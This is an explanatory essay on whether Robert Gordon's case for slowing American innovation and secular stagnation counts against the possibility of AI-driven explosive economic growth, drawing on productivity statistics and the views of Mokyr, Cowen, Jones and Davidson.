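# Slowing Innovation, Secular Stagnation and the Possibility of Explosive Growth

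## What stagnation and explosive growth mean, and the argument that links them

Long-run economic growth is the increase, over decades, in what an economy can produce. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and economists have mostly assumed that growth would continue at about that rate. Two groups of writers doubt this. One expects growth to fall, because the inventions behind twentieth-century prosperity could happen only once and the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Its best-known member is Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. The other thinks growth could rise to ten times its recent rate or more, most likely because artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much of the work, including research. Some people treat Gordon's case as a reason to dismiss a growth explosion, but whether it is a good reason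 depends on exactly what each side claims.

### Output, productivity and technology

Economists measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year, corrected for inflation. GDP divided by population is output per person, a rough gauge of the standard of living. GDP divided by hours worked is labour productivity. The growth rate of output per person is the growth rate of labour productivity plus that of hours worked per person. When baby boomers retire, hours per person fall, so labour productivity can rise while output per person barely grows.

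Labour productivity itself can rise because workers have more machines, because they have had more schooling, or because someone has found a better way of doing things. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the last of these. The usual calculation is

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth,

where α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and where economists adjust both capital and labour for changes in quality. TFP is a remainder. New technology ends up in it, and so does everything else that the statisticians failed to measure, which is why it is only a rough gauge of invention.

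In *Secular Stagnation*, Gordon (2015) breaks down US economic growth from 2004 to 2014. GDP grew by 1.58% a year and hours worked by 0.36%, so output per hour grew by 1.22%. More capital and better schooling contributed 0.68 percentage points of that 1.22, and TFP contributed the other 0.54. Income per person grew by only 0.6% a year, about half as fast as output per hour, largely because a smaller share of the population was working. That 0.6% is therefore a misleading measure of innovation, because it also reflects retirement.

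### From steady growth to explosive growth

Small differences in growth rates turn into very large differences in outcome.

| Growth rate | Time to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 139 years | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 250 billion times |

The middle row of the table is close to American experience. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, finds that output per person doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957, and doubled again over the next 31. The last entry in the table is absurd, so growth of 30% could only be temporary.

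Each row describes exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays fixed, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), world growth rises linearly from about 2% a year in 2026 to 18% in 2045. That growth is super-exponential, but its equation never produces an infinite value.

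Hyperbolic growth does. Suppose that the growth rate depends on the level of output, Y, according to

growth rate = a × Y^b.

If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, which makes it bigger still, and output reaches infinity after 1/(b × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With b = 1 and g = 3%, the first doubling takes about 17 years and leaves the economy growing at 6%. The next takes about 8 years, the one after that about 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years. No real economy can do this, so the equation must fail before then, but it is still a useful description of the past if it fits the data. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that a curve of this kind fits estimates of world output back to 10,000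 BCE quite well, and that the curve goes to infinity by 2047.

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The definition depends only on speed, so an economy whose growth jumped from 3% to 35% and stayed there would qualify, even though its growth would not be hyperbolic. Growth that rose from 1% to 2% would be super-exponential but far too slow to qualify. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which world output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes growth that only restores lost output, such as the 33% growth that would follow if output fell by a quarter and recovered within a year. The two debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* also require the fast growth to last for at least a decade.

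Some people have much faster growth in mind. The philosopher Magnus Vinding points out in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that an economy doubling every two months would be growing by 6,300% a year. An argument could be good evidence against growth that fast but poor evidence against 30%. The 30% threshold also applies to the whole world's output, while Gordon writes about output per person in one country. This difference hardly matters at 30% a year, since population growth contributes almost nothing, but it matters a good deal at 2% or 3%, where growth in total output can slow simply because populations stop growing.

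### Two meanings of secular stagnation

"Secular" here means long-term. Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, introduced the phrase "secular stagnation" in the 1930s to describe a problem of weak demand. He thought firms had too little reason to invest all that households wanted to save, so the economy would go from one feeble recovery to the next.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013. In *Demand Side Secular Stagnation* (2015), he argues that when people want to save more than firms want to invest, the interest rate should fall until the two amounts match. But central banks cannot push nominal rates much below zero. If matching saving and investment at full employment requires a lower rate than that, output falls instead and may stay down indefinitely. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, similarly defines secular stagnation in *Secular Stagnation* (2015)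 as a downward drift of real interest rates, caused by an excess of desired saving over desired investment, that leaves the economy with idle capacity, slow growth or both.

Gordon instead uses "secular stagnation" to mean slow growth of potential output, the output an economy can produce without inflation speeding up. His evidence in 2015 was that American GDP had grown by 2.4% a year for five years while unemployment fell from 10% to 6%. Part of that growth came from putting idle people back to work, so potential output must have been growing more slowly than 2.4% a year. By contrast, Gordon puts American output in 1938 at roughly 20% below potential, with potential itself growing at a healthy rate.

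Summers grants that supply may have slowed, but he objects that a shortage of supply should push prices up, and inflation had been falling. He adds that a long slump can damage supply, since firms that see no customers stop investing. Gordon describes the reverse effect, in which slow potential growth gives firms less reason to invest and so reduces demand. Both diagnoses may therefore be true of the same decade.

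Only Gordon's sense of stagnation matters for the question of a growth explosion, though. He claims that the economy's capacity to produce will grow slowly, not that it will stop growing. A government can in principle fix a shortage of demand by spending more, and such a shortage is not evidence of how many good ideas are left to find. At most, it can make some of the measured slowdown look like a lack of invention when weak spending was the cause.

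### The argument and its three conclusions

The argument against a growth explosion goes roughly as follows.

1. Modern growth came mostly from a cluster of great inventions, among them electricity, the combustion engine and running water, that could happen only once.
2. The ideas that remain are harder to reach, or are worth less when someone reaches them.
3. Growth in the leading economy has already slowed.
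4. So no growth explosion will come.

The first two claims are easy to confuse. A city can go from hauled water to piped water only once, but that doesn't tell us whether another field could produce something equally valuable. The slowdown is an outcome that could have several causes. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts the growth of American output per hour in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, roughly half the rate of 1995 to 2004. The drop looks steeper because the comparison starts from a boom, and the figure alone cannot show whether researchers were running out of good ideas.

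The argument also has a gap between its first three claims and the fourth. The speed of technological progress depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find and on how much effort goes into looking for them. The fourth claim therefore follows only if research effort will not grow fast enough to offset the difficulty of finding ideas. This is quite plausible for human researchers, since population growth is slowing, but it needs a separate argument for machines that can do research.

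Three different conclusions go about under the name of stagnation:

- Growth that depends on human researchers will slow.
- Growth will not rise much this century, whatever drives it.
- The evidence rules out explosive growth.

The middle claim implies that there will be no explosive growth this century, but it is a forecast, and someone can make it while giving the opposite outcome a one-in-five chance. Ruling out explosive growth means giving it practically no chance.

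Gordon does not go that far. He limited his 2012 paper to the United States over the following 20 to 50 years, said that it did not necessarily have implications for other countries, and warned against predicting an end to innovation. One curve in the paper shows growth falling to 0.2% a year by 2100, but he called it a "provocative fantasy" and chose the number for shock value. Even on that path, American income per person nearly doubles between 2007 and 2100. His strongest general statement is that the progress of the past 250 years "could well" turn out to be a unique episode.

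Gordon's numerical forecast also supports the argument less than many readers suppose. In 2014 he predicted that US output per person would grow by 0.9% a year from 2007 to 2032, down from 2.0% between 1891 and 2007. He assumed that technology would keep advancing at its pace since 1972, and attributed the further decline to what he calls headwinds, such as an ageing population and stalled schooling. But he said he was holding back his scepticism about technology, and he doubted that AI and robots would match the advances of the previous forty years. He therefore supports the forecast that growth will not rise greatly, but only for the United States and over a few decades.

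Many economists would agree with him, for their own reasons. Davidson cites a survey of experts on growth up to 2100 in which every respondent thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year. The average forecast was 2.1%. The survey is weak evidence about explosive growth in particular, because the organisers showed respondents figures for the twentieth century only and did not ask about extreme outcomes. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has looked at AI directly. He expects it to add about 0.55% to TFP over ten years, or roughly a twentieth of a percentage point a year, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

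The writers who do apply the argument about past inventions to future explosions are fairly cautious. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, relies on Gordon and the economist Tyler Cowen, and concludes that an explosion is not the most likely outcome. In a later essay, Vinding calls each of his reasons weak on its own but thinks that together they add up to considerable doubt. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the scarcity of easy discoveries to argue against a related idea, that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. According to *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, he too goes no further than calling this unlikely until better evidence appears. In the Asterisk debate, the sceptic still gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance once AI is at work throughout the economy, while his opponent gives it 65%. *Explosive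 growth from AI automation* puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

So the people whose work might support the claim that slowing innovation rules out explosive growth rarely make it. They disagree about how much the slowdown should lower the odds, and Davidson shows that the effect might be small. He considers stagnation highly plausible, because ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth declines. He also considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible, though far from certain, because a richer economy could build more AI researchers, even though richer people have tended to have fewer children.

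## Robert Gordon's case that the great inventions could happen only once

Gordon starts by noting that economic growth is recent. Output per person in Britain grew by only about 0.2% a year between 1300 and 1700, and growth didn't begin to speed up until around 1750. In the figures he compiled in 2012, frontier growth rose slowly to a little over 1% a year by 1906, peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and has fallen in steps since. He explains the rise and fall by arguing that growth came in waves, each from a particular set of inventions.

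### Three industrial revolutions

Gordon dates the main inventions of the first industrial revolution to 1750–1830. They include the steam engine, machines for spinning cotton, and the early railways and steamships. The second revolution ran from 1870 to 1900 and produced what he calls the great inventions. The third began around 1960, when businesses started using computers, and continued with the web and the mobile phone.

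He thinks the second revolution mattered far more than the other two. Inventors produced electric light and a workable combustion engine within three months of each other in late 1879. The number of city waterworks in the United States rose tenfold between 1870 and 1900. The telephone, the phonograph and motion pictures arrived at around the same time. People then spent decades improving these inventions and combining them into others, such as lifts, lorries, aeroplanes, household appliances and supermarkets. American cities had most of this by 1929. Television, air conditioning and the interstate highways followed, and by about 1970 the process was largely complete.

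Much of Gordon's evidence describes daily life before the great inventions. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. A city horse produced 20 to 50 pounds of manure a day, which people had to shovel up. Life expectancy was 45 years in 1870, compared with 79 recently. Gordon also sorted occupations into pleasant and unpleasant ones, counting farm work, manual labour and domestic service as unpleasant. By this admittedly crude measure, 87% of American jobs were unpleasant in 1870 and 22% in 2010.

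Gordon describes the revolutions convincingly, but the boundaries he draws between them are partly a choice. He credits the second revolution with antibiotics, which came in the 1930s and 1940s, because he groups them with chemistry. Yet he puts computers in a separate revolution, even though they run on electricity. Someone who counted computers as a late offshoot of electricity would conclude that the benefits of the great inventions were still arriving in the 1990s.

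The growth record also fits his dates only loosely. Output per person grew slowly between 1906 and 1928, while electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading through American cities. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects the data are faulty. Growth was fastest between 1928 and 1950, a period that includes the Great Depression and the Second World War. He attributes this partly to technology developed in the 1930s and partly to military production. He allows the first revolution as much as 150 years to have its full effect, the second about 100, and the third far less. Because he allows such different delays, it would be hard to find a growth record inconsistent with his account.

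### Changes that could happen only once

Gordon's best-known claim is that many improvements of that century could not happen again. Speed of travel is his favourite example. Until about 1830, people and goods moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. By 1958 passengers were crossing continents at 550 miles an hour in the Boeing 707. Airliners have not become faster since, and now fly a little slower to save fuel.

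Gordon's other examples are also changes that could happen only once. American homes used to be freezing in winter and stifling in summer, and heating and air conditioning now keep them at about 72 degrees Fahrenheit (22°C) all year. The population went from 75% rural to 80% urban. Running water meant that people no longer had to haul water, and cars and lorries replaced horses on the streets. After 1970, in Gordon's view, only second-round improvements remained, such as regional jets, suburban ring roads, and central air conditioning in place of window units.

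Some of these examples have true ceilings, since a room at a comfortable temperature cannot become more comfortable by getting warmer, and no country can be more than 100% urban. The limit on travel speed is at least partly economic. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for nearly three decades but cost too much to run, and cheaper energy or better engines could raise the limit. Gordon's claim is strongest where people already have as much of something as they want.

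### What computers added to productivity

To connect these changes to growth, Gordon compares labour productivity in four periods.

| Period | Growth of US output per hour | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% a year | The great inventions and their offshoots |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% a year | The benefits of the great inventions had mostly run out |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% a year | The internet, the web and online commerce |
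| 2004–2012 | 1.3% a year | The digital gains had faded |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the view that computers were revolutionary, because firms were adopting them throughout that period. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961. Airline reservation systems came in the 1970s, and bar-code scanners and cash machines were spreading by 1980. Gordon accepts the economist Daniel Sichel's explanation that computers were still too small a part of the country's equipment to affect the total much. By the time they were a larger part, many of the tedious clerical jobs had already gone. He thinks the inventions after 2000 mostly gave people smaller and better devices for communication and entertainment, which did little to replace labour.

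He then estimates how much of the loss after 1972 the digital revival made up. If output per hour had kept growing at its 1972–96 rate, it would have reached $49.60 by 2012, in 2005 prices. It actually reached $53.90. If it had kept growing at its 1948–72 rate instead, it would have reached $83.20. So

gain from the revival = 53.90 ÷ 49.60 − 1 ≈ 9%

loss after 1972 = 83.20 ÷ 49.60 − 1 ≈ 68%

share of the loss made up = 9 ÷ 68 ≈ 13%.

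The arithmetic is right, but the 13% covers only the revival of 1996–2004, not the whole contribution of computers. The $49.60 path already includes whatever computers added between 1972 and 1996, and Gordon says growth in those years would have been even slower without them. The 13% also depends on the benchmark. His figures imply that productivity grew by about 2.7% a year in 1948–72, well above the 2.3% average for 1891–1972. With the longer average as the benchmark, the loss would be about 43%, and the revival would have made up about a fifth of it. The calculation also measures the value of the great inventions only if they account for all the fast growth before 1972. Still, the internet made up only a small part of the loss in any of these versions.

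Gordon's 2012 paper also unfairly compares the eight good years of the digital revolution with the 81 years from 1891 to 1972, because it counts the whole era for the great inventions but only the best stretch for computers. *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon, 2018) makes a better comparison, between five decades of rapid growth from 1920 to 1970 and one decade from 1996 to 2006. The gap in length is smaller but still large. Gordon attributes it to how much of life each set of inventions affected. Computers transformed office work everywhere, but they changed construction, mining, transport, education and health care much less.

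### Running water or the iPad

In talks, Gordon has asked audiences to choose between two options. In option A, they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop with access to Amazon, but can use nothing invented after 2002. In option B, they get everything invented in the decade after 2002, including Facebook and the iPad, but have to carry in their water, carry out their waste, and walk to an outhouse at 3 a.m. in the rain. Audiences laugh because nearly everyone would choose A.

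This is good evidence that people value running water more than a decade's worth of portable electronics, and a useful corrective for anyone who judges progress by how exciting the latest gadgets are. But it is poor evidence that innovation slowed down, because most people would probably also choose running water over everything invented in the 1950s, when productivity was growing fast. Almost any decade would lose this comparison, since it sets whatever happened to arrive in those ten years against one of the most valuable things people have ever built.

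The choice also concerns how much people value something, which can differ greatly from what it adds to measured output. A household that no longer hauls water gains a lot of time and comfort, most of which never enters GDP. When others object that the statistics omit the benefits of smartphones and free websites, Gordon replies that they also omitted much of the benefit of electric light, refrigeration and the control of infectious disease.

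### The headwinds and the exercise in subtraction

Gordon's most widely quoted numbers come from a separate argument about six headwinds, in which he assumes that innovation does not slow down. He starts from the 1.8% a year by which American output per person grew between 1987 and 2007. He considers this generous, since those years include the internet boom and repeating them would take another invention of similar importance. He then subtracts the effect of each headwind in turn. The last column below addresses whether each would still matter if machines did most of the work.

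| Headwind | Growth left after subtracting it | If machines did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers retire, so hours worked per person fall | 1.6% | Would matter little for production, which would no longer depend much on human hours |
| Schooling stops improving | 1.4% | Would matter less, except in the jobs that people kept |
| Inequality keeps rising | 0.9% | Could get much worse if income moved from wages to the owners of machines |
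| Globalisation puts pressure on wages | 0.7% | Machines, more than foreign workers, would be the competition |
| Energy taxes and environmental costs rise | 0.5% | Would still matter, perhaps more, because machines need energy and materials |
| Households and government repay debt | 0.2% | Would matter less, because debts shrink relative to income when output grows fast |

The first two steps concern output per person, and solid evidence supports them. Women's move into paid work between 1965 and 1990 raised hours worked per person, and retirement is now lowering them. The average American's schooling rose from 7.6 years in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, but only to 14.0 by 2016. In the 2018 paper, Gordon cites estimates that education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80 and 0.26 in 1980–2005, and a forecast of 0.10 for 2014–24.

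After 1.4%, Gordon switches to measuring the consumption of the poorest 99% of Americans. The biggest subtraction, for inequality, is based on 1993–2008, when average household income grew by 1.3% a year but the income of the bottom 99% grew by only 0.75%. This gap is serious for the people affected, but it does not directly change how fast the economy grows. Among the remaining subtractions, Gordon says globalisation also lowers average income, while debt repayment holds consumption below output without necessarily slowing output.

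The think tank ITIF (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) objected to a later version of the forecast in *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014). It argued that Gordon's paper has little to do with economic growth and is mostly about taxes, transfer payments and inequality. That is too harsh, because he does forecast growth in output per person, at 0.9%, but it is a fair description of his lowest numbers. The 0.2% at the end of the subtraction is growth in the consumption of the bottom 99%, while the 0.2% on his "fantasy" curve for 2100 is growth in output per person. Gordon uses one to make the other plausible, although they measure different things.

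The headwinds are also a weak basis for a forecast as far ahead as 2100, because most of them lower growth only while they are getting worse. The baby boomers will finish retiring. The richest 1% cannot take a growing share of income forever. Once households have repaid their debts, their consumption can grow as fast as their income again. Growth would stay near 0.2% only if new headwinds replaced the old ones.

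Very little of this applies to an economy in which machines do most of the work. Retirement and schooling, the headwinds that most clearly slow production today, both work through human labour. Energy is the main exception. Gordon had carbon taxes in mind, but an economy full of machines could run into a more basic shortage of power and materials. Inequality would also remain important, since output could grow very fast while most people gained little. Machines may never do most of the work, and as long as people do, retirement and schooling apply in full as headwinds.

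### From "only once" to "never again"

Every invention can happen only once, including mechanised spinning and the railway, but electricity still followed those two. Gordon's reasoning would have badly misled people in 1891, when electric light and the combustion engine were already twelve years old. In his own data, American output per hour grew by just 0.68% a year between 1872 and 1891. An economist writing then could have pointed to that slow growth and argued that the railways had already connected the cities, which could not be done for the first time again.

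The conclusion that no comparable cluster of inventions can follow therefore needs a further premise. One possibility is that people have only a few basic needs and the great inventions met most of them. Gordon comes close to this when he lists city living, fast travel, comfortable rooms and the near-elimination of heavy manual labour as things already achieved, and infers that the potential for equally basic inventions is limited. This is quite persuasive about life at home. But he draws the list from what inventors have already done, so it can include only needs already met. People still age and fall ill. They also still do most of the work, because the great inventions replaced a lot of physical labour but much less mental labour.

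Machines that could do nearly all mental work would be another change that could happen only once, and that change is not complete. Gordon's argument is about finished changes, so it gives no reason to think that an unfinished one will be small. Growth might well slow down again afterwards, as it did after electrification, but explosive growth does not have to be permanent.

Another possible premise is that valuable inventions remain but cost too much to reach. Gordon points to medicine, where the cost of each new drug has risen steeply and most new drugs treat fairly rare conditions. If other research works like this, human researchers will achieve less for the same effort. Whether this would also hold for machines depends on how cheaply people could make more of them, which Gordon does not discuss.

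A third argument is that future inventions will affect too little of the economy. This would explain why the internet produced a short boom and electricity a long one. But the next technology may not be as narrow as the internet, and people have to examine a technology to find out how many kinds of work it can do.

Gordon does not commit himself to the strong conclusion. In 2012 he warned against predicting an end to innovation and cited famous misjudgements, including an 1876 Western Union memo that dismissed the telephone. In 2018 he denied claiming that everything important had already been invented. By then his argument was more modest. He said that forecasting technology is more feasible over 25 years than over 50 or 100, looked at the inventions already in view, and judged that none of them would raise productivity growth sharply. This is a sensible way to forecast when inventions take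 decades to spread, but the forecast then depends much more on how well he judged each invention than on the claim that the great inventions could happen only once.

### Mokyr's taller ladders

Gordon's most prominent critic is Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate and economic historian in the same department at Northwestern. Mokyr agrees that growth before 1750 was slow and easily reversed, but gives a different account of what changed. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2017) argues that people before the Industrial Revolution invented plenty of useful things without knowing why they worked. They made iron without metallurgy and practised medicine without microbiology. Such progress runs into diminishing returns because tinkering can discover only so much. Growth became lasting once inventors could draw on systematic knowledge of nature.

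Technology helped science in return, sometimes by giving scientists something to explain. Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824 after watching a steam engine at work, and Ludwig Prandtl worked out the theory of wings after the Wright brothers flew. More often, technology gave scientists better instruments. The telescope, microscope and barometer made much of the seventeenth-century scientific revolution possible, and better microscopes helped establish that germs cause disease. X-ray crystallography, a way to work out the structure of molecules from how they scatter X-rays, led to the discovery of DNA's structure and contributed to 29 other projects that won Nobel Prizes.

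Mokyr answers the low-hanging-fruit claim by arguing that science lets people build taller ladders and reach higher fruit. He expects large advances in areas such as materials, gene editing, medicine and artificial intelligence, but his case does not depend on any one of them. He sees no technological reason for growth in economic welfare to slow, and is more concerned about corruption and bad government. He still seems to hold a similar view. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* presented him as less worried about AI than about the institutions around it.

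Mokyr's history shows convincingly that the supply of discoveries is not fixed, which is a reason to reject the idea that invention must run out. But his examples cannot settle whether invention will speed up or slow down, because that depends on whether research tools improve faster than discoveries become harder to make. If new instruments open up new fields but each advance in those fields takes many more people, growth could slow even though Mokyr is right about how science works.

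Mokyr wrote that new technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the American Civil War. In reply, Gordon takes the foreseeable future to be 50 years and calculates how fast productivity would have to grow. It has grown by about 2% a year since 1865, so fitting 150 years of progress into 50 would require three times that rate, or 6% a year. He calls this astounding and lists the advances those 50 years would have to match, from electricity and indoor plumbing to antibiotics and the smartphone.

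The calculation makes a vague prediction concrete, but Gordon chose the 50-year period himself. Over a century, the same progress would require growth of only 3% a year. He also treats 6% as obviously unbelievable, which is fair if people keep making discoveries at roughly the past rate. Someone who expects machines to take over research would not accept that condition. Even on Gordon's reading, Mokyr is not predicting explosive growth, because 6% is about a fifth of the 30% threshold.

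Mokyr and Gordon disagree more deeply about what to count. Mokyr accuses economists of "TFP-fetishism", since they designed GDP for an economy of wheat and steel and it misses many improvements in services and digital products. He imagines replacing a coal plant that makes electricity at 15 cents per unit with a wind farm that makes it at 15.5 cents. Measured TFP falls by about 3%, although the wind farm avoids damage to the climate that nobody was paying for. He adds that past growth looks better than it was, because nobody subtracted the harm from leaded petrol or ruined fisheries. Gordon partly agrees about the facts, but he sees them as a reason to expect slow growth, where Mokyr sees a fault in the measure. He too doubts that renewable energy, new materials and molecular biology will do much for measured productivity, and observes that solar panels and wind turbines save labour in generating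 electricity but not in distributing it or repairing the lines.

Gordon's measure is the relevant one for explosive growth, which is defined in terms of output. A century of remarkable inventions that barely showed up in GDP would prove Mokyr right about innovation but would not count as explosive growth.

Mokyr's remaining objection is that technologies with many uses, such as steam and electricity, took decades to have large effects. In 1775, an observer in Britain could have said that steam power was nothing new, since Thomas Newcomen's engine dated from 1712, and that its effects so far were minimal. This is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because its first decades were disappointing, but it applies equally to technologies that never amount to much.

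The economist Brad DeLong questions the idea that growth comes in waves. In Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), he sees growth as more incremental than Gordon does, and suspects that people have mistaken political failures in managing demand and distributing income for failures of innovation. If growth is mostly the sum of many small improvements, the end of a few big ones matters much less.

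### Cowen's plateau

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reached a similar diagnosis slightly earlier. Respekt's *Muž, který předpověděl příchod AI, si s vámi chce promluvit o budoucnosti* quotes him as saying in 2010 that technology had hit a plateau and that, apart from the internet, material life was not so different from life in 1953. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that Americans had grown used to easy gains from free land, major technological breakthroughs, and schooling for bright children who would previously have had little education, and that these gains had largely run out. Of the three, only the breakthroughs concern what remains to be invented, and the rise in schooling is close to Gordon's education headwind.

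Unlike Gordon, Cowen expected new breakthroughs to come in time, though he did not know when. According to his book's subtitle, America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better". By a plateau he means a pause, which could be followed by a take-off. People who cite both men against a growth explosion, as Vinding does, therefore get less support from Cowen than from Gordon.

Tyler Cowen has nevertheless become one of the more cautious voices on AI. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he expects it to add about half a percentage point a year to American growth. He attributes this modest gain to slow adoption, not a lack of ideas. Institutions in roughly half the economy, including government, universities, charities and health care, resist changes that would make them more productive. Someone could accept either this forecast or his argument about low-hanging fruit and reject the other.

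### Gordon on artificial intelligence

Gordon's forecast for the coming decades depends heavily on the effects of AI, because it is the most likely candidate for a new great invention. In 2018 he expected these effects to be gradual, largely because AI was already old. Amazon's book recommendations and the voice menus of telephone helplines were forms of AI, and by his account it had been replacing workers for at least two decades without causing a boom. In a survey, business leaders had said that big data and advanced analytics had so far raised their revenue or cut their costs by less than 1%.

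Gordon was even less impressed by robots. The winning robot in a 2015 contest took 45 minutes to complete tasks such as climbing steps and turning a valve, which a person could have done in five or ten. Gordon said he played a game called "find the robot" in shops, hotels, hospitals and offices, and never found one. He also mocked the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne for what he took to be a prediction that 47% of American jobs would disappear within twenty years, pointing out that the economy had added 10 million jobs in the first four.

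Gordon's argument described the economy of 2018 accurately, but it was a weak guide to later decades because it treated AI as a single product that people had already tried. Systems that recommend books and systems that can write software are both called AI and share some mathematics, but they can replace very different amounts of labour. Someone in 1775 could have made the same mistake by judging steam power by Newcomen's engine, when James Watt's new one was about to do far more. AI has improved enormously since 2018, and Gordon's examples are out of date.

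His overall view had changed little by March 2025, when he told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that AI was "not going to be a revolution". He expected it to raise productivity, though less than electricity or computers had. He said smartphones and apps were minor compared with the change from horses to lorries and from trains to planes. He also doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of tasks to make much difference to the whole economy. This last argument is better than the one about AI being old, because the share of tasks AI can automate is what matters. More capable AI could overturn it, and Gordon said he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him.

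By 2026 Gordon expected AI to have a much bigger effect on jobs. Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A* reports his prediction that within five years AI will transform or eliminate about a third of white-collar occupations in the United States. He compared it to the spreadsheet, which eliminated bookkeeping jobs in the 1980s before it created better-paid ones for financial analysts, and he warned that such transitions can take years. "Transform" could mean much less than "eliminate", but the forecast is still a striking change from eight years earlier, when he expected AI to replace jobs in a steady, evolutionary way.

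It is also hard to reconcile with slow productivity growth. Mokyr complained in 2017 that pessimists cannot worry about machines taking people's jobs and about stagnant output per worker at the same time. If firms produce as much as before with far fewer office workers, output per hour rises in those firms. Productivity across the whole economy would fail to rise only if the displaced workers moved into much less productive jobs, or if most of the occupations changed without saving much labour. Either could happen during a slow transition of the kind Gordon describes. Gordon bet the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity would grow by less than 1.8% a year this decade, and he is currently losing. However, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

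## How far growth has slowed since the 1960s, and why

American growth slowed in the early 1970s and again in the 2000s, and has partly recovered since 2019. In the table below, output per person covers the whole economy and comes from the national accounts. The two productivity columns cover private business outside farming, which is about three-quarters of the economy. The productivity figures from 1990 onwards come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), and those in the first two rows are approximate.

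| Period | Output per person | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.5% a year | 2.8% a year | about 2% a year |
| 1973–90 | 2.0% | 1.4% | about 0.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–07 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The second slowdown began around 2000 in output per person and several years later in output per hour. Between 2000 and 2007, output per hour grew almost as fast as it had after the war. But hours worked in business grew by only 0.1% a year while the population grew by about 1%, so output per person rose slowly.

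The extent of the recovery also depends on the measure. Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since 2019, the same as its average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But TFP, which tracks technology more closely, is growing at about half its early post-war rate.

Growth slowed more in other rich countries than in the United States. In France, West Germany and Italy, output per hour grew by around 5% a year or more in the 1960s, but has grown by less than 1% a year since 2007. Much of the early growth came from rebuilding after the war and copying American methods, which could last only until those countries had nearly caught up. The end of catch-up doesn't explain why they have since fallen behind again. The Productivity Institute (2025) attributes the American lead to faster TFP growth, which it credits to research and to the ease with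 which new firms enter and workers change jobs. European firms can read the same research papers as American ones, so a widening gap suggests that part of Europe's slowdown comes from how ideas are used rather than from a shortage of them.

World output per person grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, by about 1.5% a year in the last quarter of the 20th century, and slightly faster after 2000, when China and India were catching up with richer countries. Catching up relies mostly on technology that already exists, so US growth is a better guide to how quickly people find new ideas.

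### Gordon's rise and fall, and Jones's steady 2%

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes American growth as remarkably stable. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), he reports that output per person rose nearly seventeenfold between 1870 and 2014, an average of about 2% a year. On a chart where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, output per person follows nearly a straight line, apart from a large dip during the Great Depression. Gordon, by contrast, sees growth speeding up until the middle of the twentieth century and slowing afterwards.

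Jones and Gordon differ partly because they divide up the years differently. Jones's own figures show growth of 1.8% a year in 1870–1929, 2.5% in 1950–73, 1.8% in 1973–95 and 2.1% in 1995–2007, which are consistent with the rise and fall Gordon describes. The drop from 2.5% to 1.8%, kept up for 22 years, lowers output by about 15%. A 15% difference in income would matter a lot to most households, but it is easy to miss on a chart showing a seventeenfold increase, where it takes up about a twentieth of the height.

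The rest comes from the choice between output per person and output per hour. Before 1970 the working week was getting shorter, so output per hour grew faster than output per person. After 1970, women and baby boomers moved into paid work, so output per person grew faster than output per hour. The slowdown after 1970 therefore looks smaller in Jones's measure, output per person, than in Gordon's usual measure, output per hour.

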